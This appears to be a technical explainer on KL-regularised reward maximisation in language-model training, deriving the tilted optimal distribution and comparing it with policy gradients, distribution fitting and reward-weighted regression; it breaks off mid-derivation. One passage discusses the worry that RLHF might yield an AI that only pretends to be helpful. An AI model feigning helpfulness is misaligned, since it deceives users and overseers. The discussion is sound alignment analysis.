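# KL-regularised reward maximisation and its equivalence to reward-weighted regression, rejection sampling and best-of-n in language-model training

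## The KL-regularised objective and the distribution that maximises it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on text, so that its responses score higher on some measure of quality. Developers first obtain a reward function, which gives each response a number. This is often a second model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the one they started with. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The combined goal is usually called KL-regularised reward maximisation.

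Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the mathematics of the KL-regularised objective to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the results on their own. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty for fine-tuning language models in 2019. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is still the most popular way to restrain RLHF training. Some researchers who train models on long chains of reasoning now leave it out because they consider it needlessly conservative.

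A developer can also use a reward function without reinforcement learning. One way is to draw responses from the model and fine-tune it on them, giving more weight to those with higher reward. Another is to fine-tune only on the responses that pass some test. A third is to leave the model unchanged, draw n responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward. Much of the literature treats these simpler procedures as equivalent to RLHF or as approximations to it. How far that is right depends on the exact objective, the distribution that maximises it, and the meaning of "equivalent".

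### Responses, rewards and a four-answer example

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response y gives the probability of the response as a whole:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

So a language model is, for each prompt, a probability distribution over complete responses, which is also how Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, introduces the subject. The token-by-token structure matters for computation but plays no part in what follows. In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, a whole response counts as a single action, it receives a single reward, and it has no influence on which prompt comes next. (An agent that acts over many turns needs a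 longer-horizon version.)

Two such distributions appear throughout. The reference model, π0, is the model before reward training. The policy, π, is the model in training, and it normally starts as a copy of π0. The x can be dropped when only one prompt is involved.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the model gives better answers less often. Its mean reward is 0.30·1 + 0.15·2 + 0.05·3 = 0.75.

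If mean reward were the only goal, the best policy would answer D every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that the optimal policy would collapse even with a perfect reward function and unlimited sampling, because expected reward contains no term for variety. In practice, collapse makes text repetitive and less fluent, and they list examples from translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue. A second reason not to maximise reward alone is that a learned reward is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on.

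### KL divergence and the objective

For two distributions p and q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL(p‖q) is the average, over samples from p, of how much more probable the sample is under p than under q, on a logarithmic scale (in nats, if the logarithm is natural). It is never negative. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, −KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(q/p) is at most Σ p·(q/p − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if p and q are the same distribution, a fact that nearly all of this section uses.

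KL divergence is not symmetric, because it averages over samples from the distribution named first. For a policy that always answers D, the divergence from the policy to the reference model is log(1/0.05), about 3.00 nats, since the reference model gives D probability 0.05. The divergence from the reference model to the policy is infinite, because half the reference model's samples are A and the policy gives A probability zero.

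The objective is then

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E_π[r] is the mean reward of responses drawn from the policy. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It has a concrete meaning as a price, in units of reward, for each nat of drift. The policy comes first in the divergence, and this has a practical advantage, since one can estimate the penalty from the policy's own samples by subtracting the log-probability under π0 from the log-probability under π. It also means that the penalty is heavy where the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that are very rare under the reference model, and infinite where π0 gives them none at all.

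*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) both use β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so a large β in those papers means a weak penalty.

At β = 1, the reference model's J equals its mean reward, 0.75, because its KL penalty is zero. The policy that always answers D has a reward of 3 and a KL penalty of 2.996 nats, so its J is 0.004, which is far worse than leaving the reference model unchanged.

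### Deriving the tilted distribution

The best policy lies somewhere between those two, and calculus finds it. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised text generation, gives the textbook route. Write the objective as one sum,

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ]

and look for its maximum subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

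r(y) − β·( log( π(y)/π0(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) · exp( (λ − β)/β )

The last factor is the same for every response, so its only job is to make the total come to 1. Calling it 1/Z, the solution is

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,  with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

This distribution, called the tilted distribution, is the only maximiser because the objective is strictly concave when β is positive. Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

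For the four answers at β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which sum to Z = 3.428. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities, 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. Mean reward rises from 0.75 to 1.76, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.53 nats, and J is 1.23.

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging shows why π* is the optimum: r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = β·log Z. The left-hand side is a response's reward minus its contribution to the penalty, and at π* it has the same value for every response (1.23 for A, B, C and D in the example). If it were higher for one response than another, moving a little probability towards the higher one would raise J.

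π* depends on the rewards only through their differences, because the ratio π*(y)/π*(y′) equals π0(y)/π0(y′) times exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β). If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by β, the odds of y against y′ are e (about 2.72) times what they are under π0. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Doubling both β and all the rewards also leaves π* unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. A response with probability zero under π0 also has probability zero under π*, however large its reward.

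With many prompts, J is an average over them, and each prompt has its own π* and Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that maximising J therefore reduces to solving a separate problem for each prompt. This requires a policy that can choose its distribution for each prompt independently. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a training step that improves the answer to one prompt may worsen the answer to another.

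Nobody can write out π* in full for a real model, because Z is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ responses of twenty tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of compute. But π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is easy to compute for any single response, so one can know π* up to a constant factor without being able to sample from it.

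### Reward maximisation as distribution fitting

The formula for π* tells one where the maximum is. It leaves open how other policies compare, and a slightly different piece of algebra settles that. Take −β out of the sum for J:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π0(y)·exp( r(y)/β ) ] )

The term in square brackets is Z·π*(y), by the definition of π*. Substituting and separating out Z gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

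This identity holds for every policy π, and its first term does not depend on π, so maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved this as a theorem about language-model training in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and noted that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. The identity also gives a second proof, without calculus, that π* is the unique maximiser, since the divergence is zero at π* and positive for every other policy.

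Four policies for the running example show it at work, all at β = 1:

| Policy | Mean reward | KL(π‖π0) | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| All four answers equally often | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 0 |

In each row the last two columns add up to 1.23, which is log Z. A policy's shortfall from the best achievable score is β times its divergence from π*, a quantity that *How to post-train on a surrogate* calls regret. People often confuse the two divergences in the table. KL(π‖π0), the penalty, measures drift from the starting point and is zero before training begins. KL(π‖π*) measures distance from the target, and training is supposed to reduce it to zero while the penalty rises.

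The identity still holds when the policy cannot reach π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states that in any restricted set of policies, such as those that a particular network can represent, the policy with the highest J is the one with the lowest KL(π‖π*). This does not guarantee that a given training run will find that policy.

### Strong and weak penalties

The target itself depends on β, and over the usual range it changes a great deal.

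| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(π*‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.138 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 2.94 | 2.72 |

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) tends to 1 for every response, so the target approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, the probability of the response with the highest reward, here D, tends to 1, and the target's divergence from the reference model tends to 3.00 nats.

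Suppose that C also had a reward of 3, tying with D. With β exactly zero, every way of dividing the probability between C and D would be equally good. With any positive β, the best distribution is unique and C and D keep their reference odds of three to one, so as β approaches zero the target tends to 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. The most important case of such ties is a right-or-wrong reward, which gives all correct responses the same value.

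When an experiment produces a policy with little variety, the cause may be a narrow target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the regulariser together define the target, and that common settings, such as weak regularisation, specify targets with concentrated mass. A policy that answers D 95% of the time at β = 0.25 has fitted its target almost perfectly, and its lack of variety comes from the choice of β.

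Varying β gives the best possible trade-offs between reward and divergence from π0, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes. A policy with the same mean reward as π* and a smaller divergence from π0 would have a higher J, which is impossible because π* maximises J. In the example, any policy with a mean reward of 1.76 therefore has a divergence of at least 0.53 nats. A cruder policy that answers D outright 45% of the time, and otherwise samples from the reference model, has the same mean reward but a divergence of 0.77 nats.

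Along this curve, the early gains in mean reward require little divergence. Let V be the variance of the reward under the reference model, 0.79 in the example. For a weak tilt, the gain in mean reward is close to V/β and the divergence is close to V/(2β²). The gain therefore grows with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence only about doubles the gain. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that mean reward was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues listed this pattern as something their Bayesian account did not yet explain. Given the weak-tilt calculation, we would expect the pattern early in a run, provided the policy stays close to the tilted family. The calculation does not justify expecting it late in a run, where the linear relationship would need another explanation.

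### Forward and reverse fits

Since KL divergence has two directions, there are two ways to fit a policy to π*.

A reverse KL fit chooses the policy that minimises KL(π‖π*), with samples drawn from the policy itself. By the identity above, this is KL-regularised reward maximisation under another name. A forward KL fit chooses the policy that minimises KL(π*‖π). Written out, that is

KL(π*‖π) = Σ π*(y)·log π*(y) − Σ π*(y)·log π(y)

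and only the last term involves the policy. Minimising it means making samples from π* as probable as possible, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with π* as the source of the training data. Lambert uses this pair of derivations to contrast the two main kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning as a forward fit to its data, reinforcement learning as a reverse fit to the reward-tilted target.

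A reverse fit needs samples from the policy, which are always available, and the value of π* at those samples up to a constant factor. A forward fit instead needs samples from π*, which are not directly available. One can approximate them, for instance by drawing samples from the reference model and weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β). The procedures based on supervised training use such approximations.

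If the policy can represent π* exactly, the forward and reverse KL fits have the same solution, because each divergence is zero only at π*. Otherwise their solutions may differ, with the forward fit tending to spread over the whole target and the reverse fit tending to concentrate on part of it.

### Three senses of "equivalent"

A paper's claim that two training methods are equivalent can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

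The weakest claim is that the methods have the same optimum, meaning that each would produce the same policy if it were optimised perfectly with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π* to express the reward as r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. They then assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). The term β·log Z cancels in that difference, which leaves a classification problem on a fixed set of human comparisons, with no reward model and no sampling during training. If the assumption about preferences holds and the comparisons cover the possible responses, DPO has the same optimum π* as RLHF, although the two procedures are otherwise different.

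*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that any fine-tuned model is the exact KL-regularised optimum for some reward. With β = 1, that reward is the log of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the starting model's. Substituting it into the formula for the optimum gives back the fine-tuned model. The claim that a method "implicitly maximises a KL-regularised reward" is therefore almost uninformative unless the reward was fixed in advance and is the one the developer had in mind.

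Having the same loss, or at least the same gradient, is a stronger property than having the same optimum. Two methods with the same gradient take the same steps from the same starting point, apart from sampling noise. Forward and reverse fits have different gradients, even where their optimum is identical. In the running example, suppose that each answer has an adjustable score, that its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, and that both fits start at the reference model with β = 1. The reverse fit moves the scores of A, B, C and D in proportion to −0.375, +0.075, +0.188 and +0.113, and the forward fit moves them in proportion to −0.354, −0.062, +0.173 and +0.243. Both lower A's score, but they move B's in opposite directions. The reverse fit raises C's score most and the forward fit raises D's most, because each answer's change in the reverse fit scales with how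 often the policy already gives it, and D is rare. Both fits reach probabilities of 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293 if they run for long enough, but stopping either one early gives a different model.

The third claim, that the trained models behave alike, is the one that matters to users, and a derivation can't establish it. Real training stops early, uses a finite number of samples, and changes weights that also govern responses to prompts outside the training set. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, at equal performance on the new task. So models with equal scores on a task can differ greatly elsewhere. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, with an R² of 0.96. The researchers separately tested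 two features of reinforcement learning that might explain the difference. Training on the model's own samples accounted for all of it, while lowering the probability of poor samples had no discernible effect. This is encouraging for supervised methods that train on the model's own samples, reweighted or filtered by reward, because they mainly differ from reinforcement learning in not lowering the probability of poor samples.

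## Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty

We cannot sample directly from π* for a real model, but we can estimate which small change to the policy's weights would bring the policy closer to π*. Policy-gradient methods make this estimate from the policy's own samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) states that the predominant reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models are still REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and its modern variants.

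### From samples to a gradient

In each training step, the program draws a batch of responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward function. It then computes each response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and subtracts β times the difference from the reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π0(y) )

Finally it adjusts the weights to make responses with a high R more probable and those with a low R less probable, following

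∇J = E_π[ R(y)·∇log π(y) ]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a batch is enough to estimate it. Programs usually subtract an average from every R first. This leaves the expected direction of the step unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy.

The formula needs a justification because R contains π and so changes with the weights. Differentiating Σ π(y)·R(y) by the product rule gives a second term, −β·Σ π(y)·∇log π(y), which equals −β·Σ ∇π(y). The probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to zero and the term vanishes. Korbak and colleagues stress in their paper on distribution matching that this is a special property of the KL penalty. Most rewards that depend on the policy would leave an extra term in the gradient.

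J and −β·KL(π‖π*) differ only by a constant, so they have the same maximiser and the same gradient, ∇J = −β·∇KL(π‖π*). A policy-gradient step with the KL penalty is therefore, on average, a gradient-descent step on the divergence from the tilted distribution π*.

Suppose that, in the four-answer example at β = 1, the policy currently gives all four answers equally often. R is then 0.69 for A, 1.18 for B, 1.49 for C and 1.39 for D, with an average of 1.19. The next step lowers the probability of A, raises the probabilities of C and D, and hardly changes that of B. It raises C more than D, although D has the higher reward, because the policy already gives D five times as often as the reference model does, so a penalty of log 5, or 1.61, is subtracted from D's reward. At π*, R is 1.23 for all four answers, so the update no longer favours any answer over the others.

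### Distribution collapse

With no penalty, R is the reward. If each answer has an adjustable score, as before, the gradient for that score is the answer's probability times its reward minus the policy's mean reward. At the start the mean is 0.75, and only A's reward is below it. As training raises the mean, B's score starts to fall once the mean passes 1, and C's score starts to fall once it passes 2. D is the only answer whose reward is never below the mean, so training ends with D at probability 1.

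*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the expected-reward objective, and describes a KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Under idealised training, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows, the log of the ratio between any two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. One update rule with this property multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·r(y)) at each step, for some small step size η, and rescales the total to 1. After T steps the policy is proportional to

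π0(y)·exp( ηT·r(y) )

which is the tilted distribution for β = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1, training without any penalty passes through the β = 1 target at step 10 and the β = 0.25 target, where D has 95% of the probability, at step 40. Then it carries on towards D alone. So under this rule a penalty fixes where training comes to rest, and without one the developer fixes it by ending the run.

### Training as Bayesian inference

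Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued in 2022 that the KL penalty is more than a fix added to reward maximisation. They interpret π* as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior. The evidence is the assumption that the response is optimal, and its likelihood is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). A smaller β makes the evidence stronger, and halving β squares the likelihood, which is the same as counting the evidence twice.

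A network usually can't represent the posterior exactly, so training moves it towards the nearest distribution it can represent, as measured by KL(π‖π*). Statisticians call this variational inference. They call J/β the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed log Z. In the example, J/β starts at 0.75 and can rise to 1.23.

Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target distribution from the method used to approximate it, because a bad result can come from either and the remedies differ. The exponential tilt is only one possible target. If a dialogue system must never curse, for example, a developer can assign zero probability to every response that contains a curse and keep the others in their original proportions. The developer can then train a model towards that target, or keep the old model and discard samples that contain curses. Some targets can't be expressed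 as a reward on individual responses. Korbak and colleagues give the example of requiring half of all generated texts to mention women.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also claim that divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of KL-penalised training. They call their argument a double dissociation, because reinforcement learning without the divergence term degenerates, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which fits the policy to a chosen target by minimising forward KL, gets comparable results without being reinforcement learning. Its updates look like policy-gradient updates with Z·π*(y)/π(y) as the reward, but they do not maximise that reward, since its average over the policy's samples is Z for any policy that covers the target.

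The argument has to rest on these two contrasting cases. Maximising J and minimising KL(π‖π*) are the same operation in KL-penalised training, so no experiment there could show that a result came from one rather than the other.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

The first half of the dissociation can be challenged, because reinforcement learning often works without an explicit KL penalty. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which much early RLHF work used, stops pushing a token's probability in a given direction once it has moved by more than a set fraction since the sample was drawn. In a fairly short, well-tuned run, this limit can keep the policy close enough to the reference model for the developer to drop the penalty.

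Defenders of the Bayesian reading reply that clipping and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so training with them still updates a prior. The multiplicative rule above supports this in an idealised case. Each step maximises mean reward minus 1/η times the divergence from the previous policy, and the policy stays in the tilted family throughout. But limiting each step does not limit the total change, and the policy still collapses under this rule if training continues. The dissociation therefore establishes where unpenalised training eventually leads, but short runs can avoid collapse without an explicit penalty in the objective.

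A more basic objection is that collapse onto the best answer is often desirable. An agent choosing an action usually has no reason to randomise. If a user wants ten different drafts, the reward can give a draft a lower score for resembling earlier ones, and it is not obvious why closeness to web text would produce the right variety. On this view, the KL penalty is an engineering measure that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than developers can update the reward model.

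The strength of this argument depends on how far one trusts the reward. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct, so the case for concentrating probability on correct answers is strong. A reward model trained on a limited set of human comparisons leaves out much of what the reference model has learnt from human writing, so it makes sense to keep that knowledge by using the reference model as a prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that keeping a full distribution also lets developers measure a model's uncertainty.

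The Bayesian interpretation also applies less well when a model interacts with an external system, such as a search engine. One can still define a tilted distribution over whole transcripts, and J still falls short of its upper bound by β times the divergence from that distribution. But matching the distribution could require the search engine to return helpful results more often, which the policy cannot control.

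### Conditioning a predictive model

Some alignment researchers also value the Bayesian reading for its bearing on safety. A language model trained only on text is a predictor of text, and one may be able to reason about its safety by asking what it is predicting. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that RLHF produces the original predictor conditioned on some observation rather than, say, an agent with its own goals. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the variational result holds in practice.

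Rewarding a property may only approximate conditioning the reference model on it. If the reward is 1 when a simulated camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, the tilted distribution π* multiplies the odds of a cat by exp(1/β), and it approaches the reference model conditioned on a cat only as β approaches zero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward. At β = 1, exp(r) equals that probability, so π* is exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after observing the property.

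They also raise the main objection. Training for helpfulness might condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI", but it might equally condition it on an AI that is pretending to be helpful, since both are consistent with a high reward. The formula for π* defines a single distribution for every prompt, but we can't use it to tell which of these training has produced. Two networks may agree on every training prompt and differ on others, and a penalty computed on the training prompts does not distinguish between them. So matching the right distribution in training is weaker evidence about the model's later behaviour than the word "conditioning" suggests.

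Hubinger and colleagues take the loss of variety in RLHF models as a sign that real training departs from the variational limit, but this follows only if the target distribution is itself varied.

### Targets that lack diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the KL-regularised objective often favours a policy with little diversity, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited compute. One cause is a weak penalty. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by exp(100), more than 10⁴³. The other cause is equal rewards. Responses with the same reward keep their reference odds whatever the value of β, so an unusual correct solution stays as rare relative to the common one as it was before training. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues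 that training on right-or-wrong rewards neglects rare but valid lines of reasoning.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, the more probable response under the target switches where β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under π0. For C and D this is 1/log 3, or about 0.91. The target gives C the higher probability when β is above this value, and D when it is below.

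*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does. This is consistent with the discussion above because the two papers use "collapse" in different senses. In the example at β = 0.25, A has a positive probability under the target but would turn up about once in 17,000 samples.

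GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model learned to output only one of the numbers in all but one of the ordinary runs. That number was usually 1, which the model was already more likely to output before training.

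Their formula does not fully explain this result. With equal rewards, the target preserves the original odds between 1 and 2, so it explains a lasting preference for 1 but not the disappearance of 2, unless 2 was very rare to begin with. It is even less able to explain a run that settles on 2. The path of training probably contributed. If C in the four-answer example also had a reward of 3, the first gradient step would raise C's score three times as much as D's, because the policy produces C three times as often. The odds of C over D would then exceed the target's three to one. A KL penalty eventually corrects this, but its effect is weak when β is small, and sampling noise can move the policy either way in the meantime.

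Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. Its anchor is the good response with the highest probability under the reference model. MARA replaces the reward of every other good response with the anchor's reward plus β times the anchor's reference log-probability minus that response's own. This cancels the effect of the reference model's probabilities among good responses. If C and D are both good and β = 1, C keeps its reward of 2, D gets 2 + log 3 = 3.10, and the two become equally likely under π*. In the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format.

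On open-ended chat prompts, the gains were less uniform. With the usual KL penalty, MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, against 1.32 for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each sample against the mean and spread of rewards in its group. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 to 4.14, which is within the margin of error, and a measure of diversity in meaning fell slightly.

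### A penalty in the other direction

Researchers who want more varied outputs sometimes replace KL(π‖π0) with KL(π0‖π), which is large when the policy rarely produces outputs that the reference model produces often. Some programs make this switch by accident because they differentiate an estimate of the divergence as part of the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Zhang and Ba derive the resulting gradients for the common estimators. The plain log-ratio, log(π/π0), and the GRPO estimator, w − 1 − log w with w = π0/π, both average to KL(π‖π0), but their derivatives do not average to its gradient. The derivative of the log-ratio averages to zero, so it has no effect as a penalty in the loss. The derivative of the GRPO estimator averages to the gradient of KL(π0‖π).

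The swapped penalty has a different optimum:

π(y) = β·π0(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the example at β = 1, Λ is 3.09 and the optimal probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56, compared with 0.15, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.29 under the usual penalty.

Zhang and Ba prove that the usual penalty gives the same optimum if the reward is replaced by −β·log(Λ − r(y)) plus any constant. This transformation keeps the order of the rewards and stretches the top of the scale, turning 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 0.39, 1.04 and 3.54. Equal rewards stay equal, so tied answers keep their reference odds under the swapped penalty too, and a rare correct answer does not become more likely relative to a common one. The swapped penalty does leave more probability on bad answers. At β = 0.25 it gives A a probability of 4%,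 against 0.006% under the usual penalty.

The equivalence holds only for the optimum. Λ depends on all the rewards and reference probabilities for a prompt, so a developer could not compute the transformed reward in advance. Training with the swapped penalty is also not a forward KL fit, since GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, its gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence from any fixed target.

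Experiments have given conflicting results about which direction works better. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3% with KL(π0‖π) and 36.4% with KL(π‖π0), but adding a term that keeps the policy more random raised the second figure to 42.5%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with KL(π‖π0) in mathematics, and suggests that KL(π0‖π) keeps the policy more random than is useful for that task. Both papers apply their penalties token by token, and Zhang and Ba also let the reference model change during training, so neither experiment compares the two optima above.

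### Training with little or no penalty

The first RLHF work on language models adjusted β during training, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. It set a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised or lowered β by up to 2% per update to stay near it. Many current runs have no KL penalty. The lecture shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0 and presents it as healthy. The reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the divergence from the reference model, which was logged but not penalised, rose and then fluctuated.

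Zhang and Ba, however, needed a small positive β to prevent training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights. They also changed the standard objective in two ways. First, they replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's own recent weights, which raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% under ordinary GRPO to 53.9%. Second, they penalised each token only for its own divergence, whereas the exact gradient of J also penalises it for the divergence of every later token. In their search experiments, an earlier method with a moving average and the exact whole-response penalty reached 10.6%, against 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% for GRPO with their moving average. The methods differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.

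These changes remove most of the equivalence with fitting the policy to π*. At β = 0, J is the mean reward, and every distribution over the top-scoring responses maximises it. With a moving reference model, the policy has no fixed tilted distribution to approach, because the reference follows the policy and the penalty shrinks whenever the policy changes more slowly.

A local version of the equivalence still holds. Zhang and Ba show that an ordinary policy-gradient step is also a step in a reverse KL fit to the current policy tilted by the reward. Under the multiplicative rule, many such steps add up to a tilt of the original reference model. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because it uses finite samples and changes weights that all prompts share. The policy's final distance from π0 then depends on the learning rate, the clipping and the length of the run, none of which appears in the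 formula for π*.

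## Reward-weighted regression

A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's own responses, so the program has to keep drawing new ones as the policy changes. With a large model, this sampling is a major cost. Reward-weighted regression needs only one batch of responses per round. The developer draws the batch from the model, gives each response a weight w that depends on its reward, and fine-tunes the model on the batch with the ordinary supervised loss, multiplied by the weights:

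−Σ w(yᵢ) · log π(yᵢ)

The developer can take many gradient steps on the same batch, and afterwards either stops or draws a new batch from the updated model and starts another round.

The weights must not be negative, because a negative weight pushes a response's probability down, and the loss then falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. With positive weights, the loss has a minimum because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain that negative weights eventually ruin a model trained on stored samples. Policy-gradient training on fresh samples avoids the problem because a policy rarely produces responses to which it assigns low probability.

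### From relative payoffs to robot arms

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied the relative payoff procedure, which Hinton had proposed in 1989. For a single choice among several options, it multiplies each option's probability by that option's reward divided by the mean reward. In the four-answer example, one application changes the reference model's probabilities to 0, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and raises the mean reward from 0.75 to 1.80. An ordinary gradient method is not guaranteed to increase the mean reward with a step this large. Dayan and Hinton gave conditions under which the relative payoff procedure always increases it. They proved this by mapping the procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables.

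The name comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007), which used the method to learn motor commands for simulated robot arms. The policy was a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of features of the arm's state, so minimising the weighted loss was a weighted least-squares regression, which a computer can solve in one step. A three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight in about two hours of training, with commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm took about six hours and followed its path nearly as well, though its commands were further from the optimum.

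The rewards in this problem had no lower bound, so Peters and Schaal could not use them directly as weights. They used τ·exp(−τr) instead, which gives better commands more weight only if r is read as a cost. Here τ corresponds to 1/β. After each batch, their algorithm resets τ to the reciprocal of the weighted average cost, so the weighting becomes more selective as the robot improves. In a one-dimensional example, this adjustment made learning about four times as fast.

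### The expectation-maximisation derivation

EM requires something unobserved, and the trick is to invent it. Suppose that each response y from a model p may or may not be "optimal", and that its probability of being optimal is proportional to f(r(y)), where f is never negative and never decreases as the reward rises. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, set out the derivation for language models in this form. The aim is to make an optimal response as likely as possible, which means maximising

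log Σ p(y)·f(r(y))

Now bring in a second distribution over responses, q. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum turns it into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log Σ p(y)·f(r(y)) ≥ E_q[log f(r)] − KL(q‖p)

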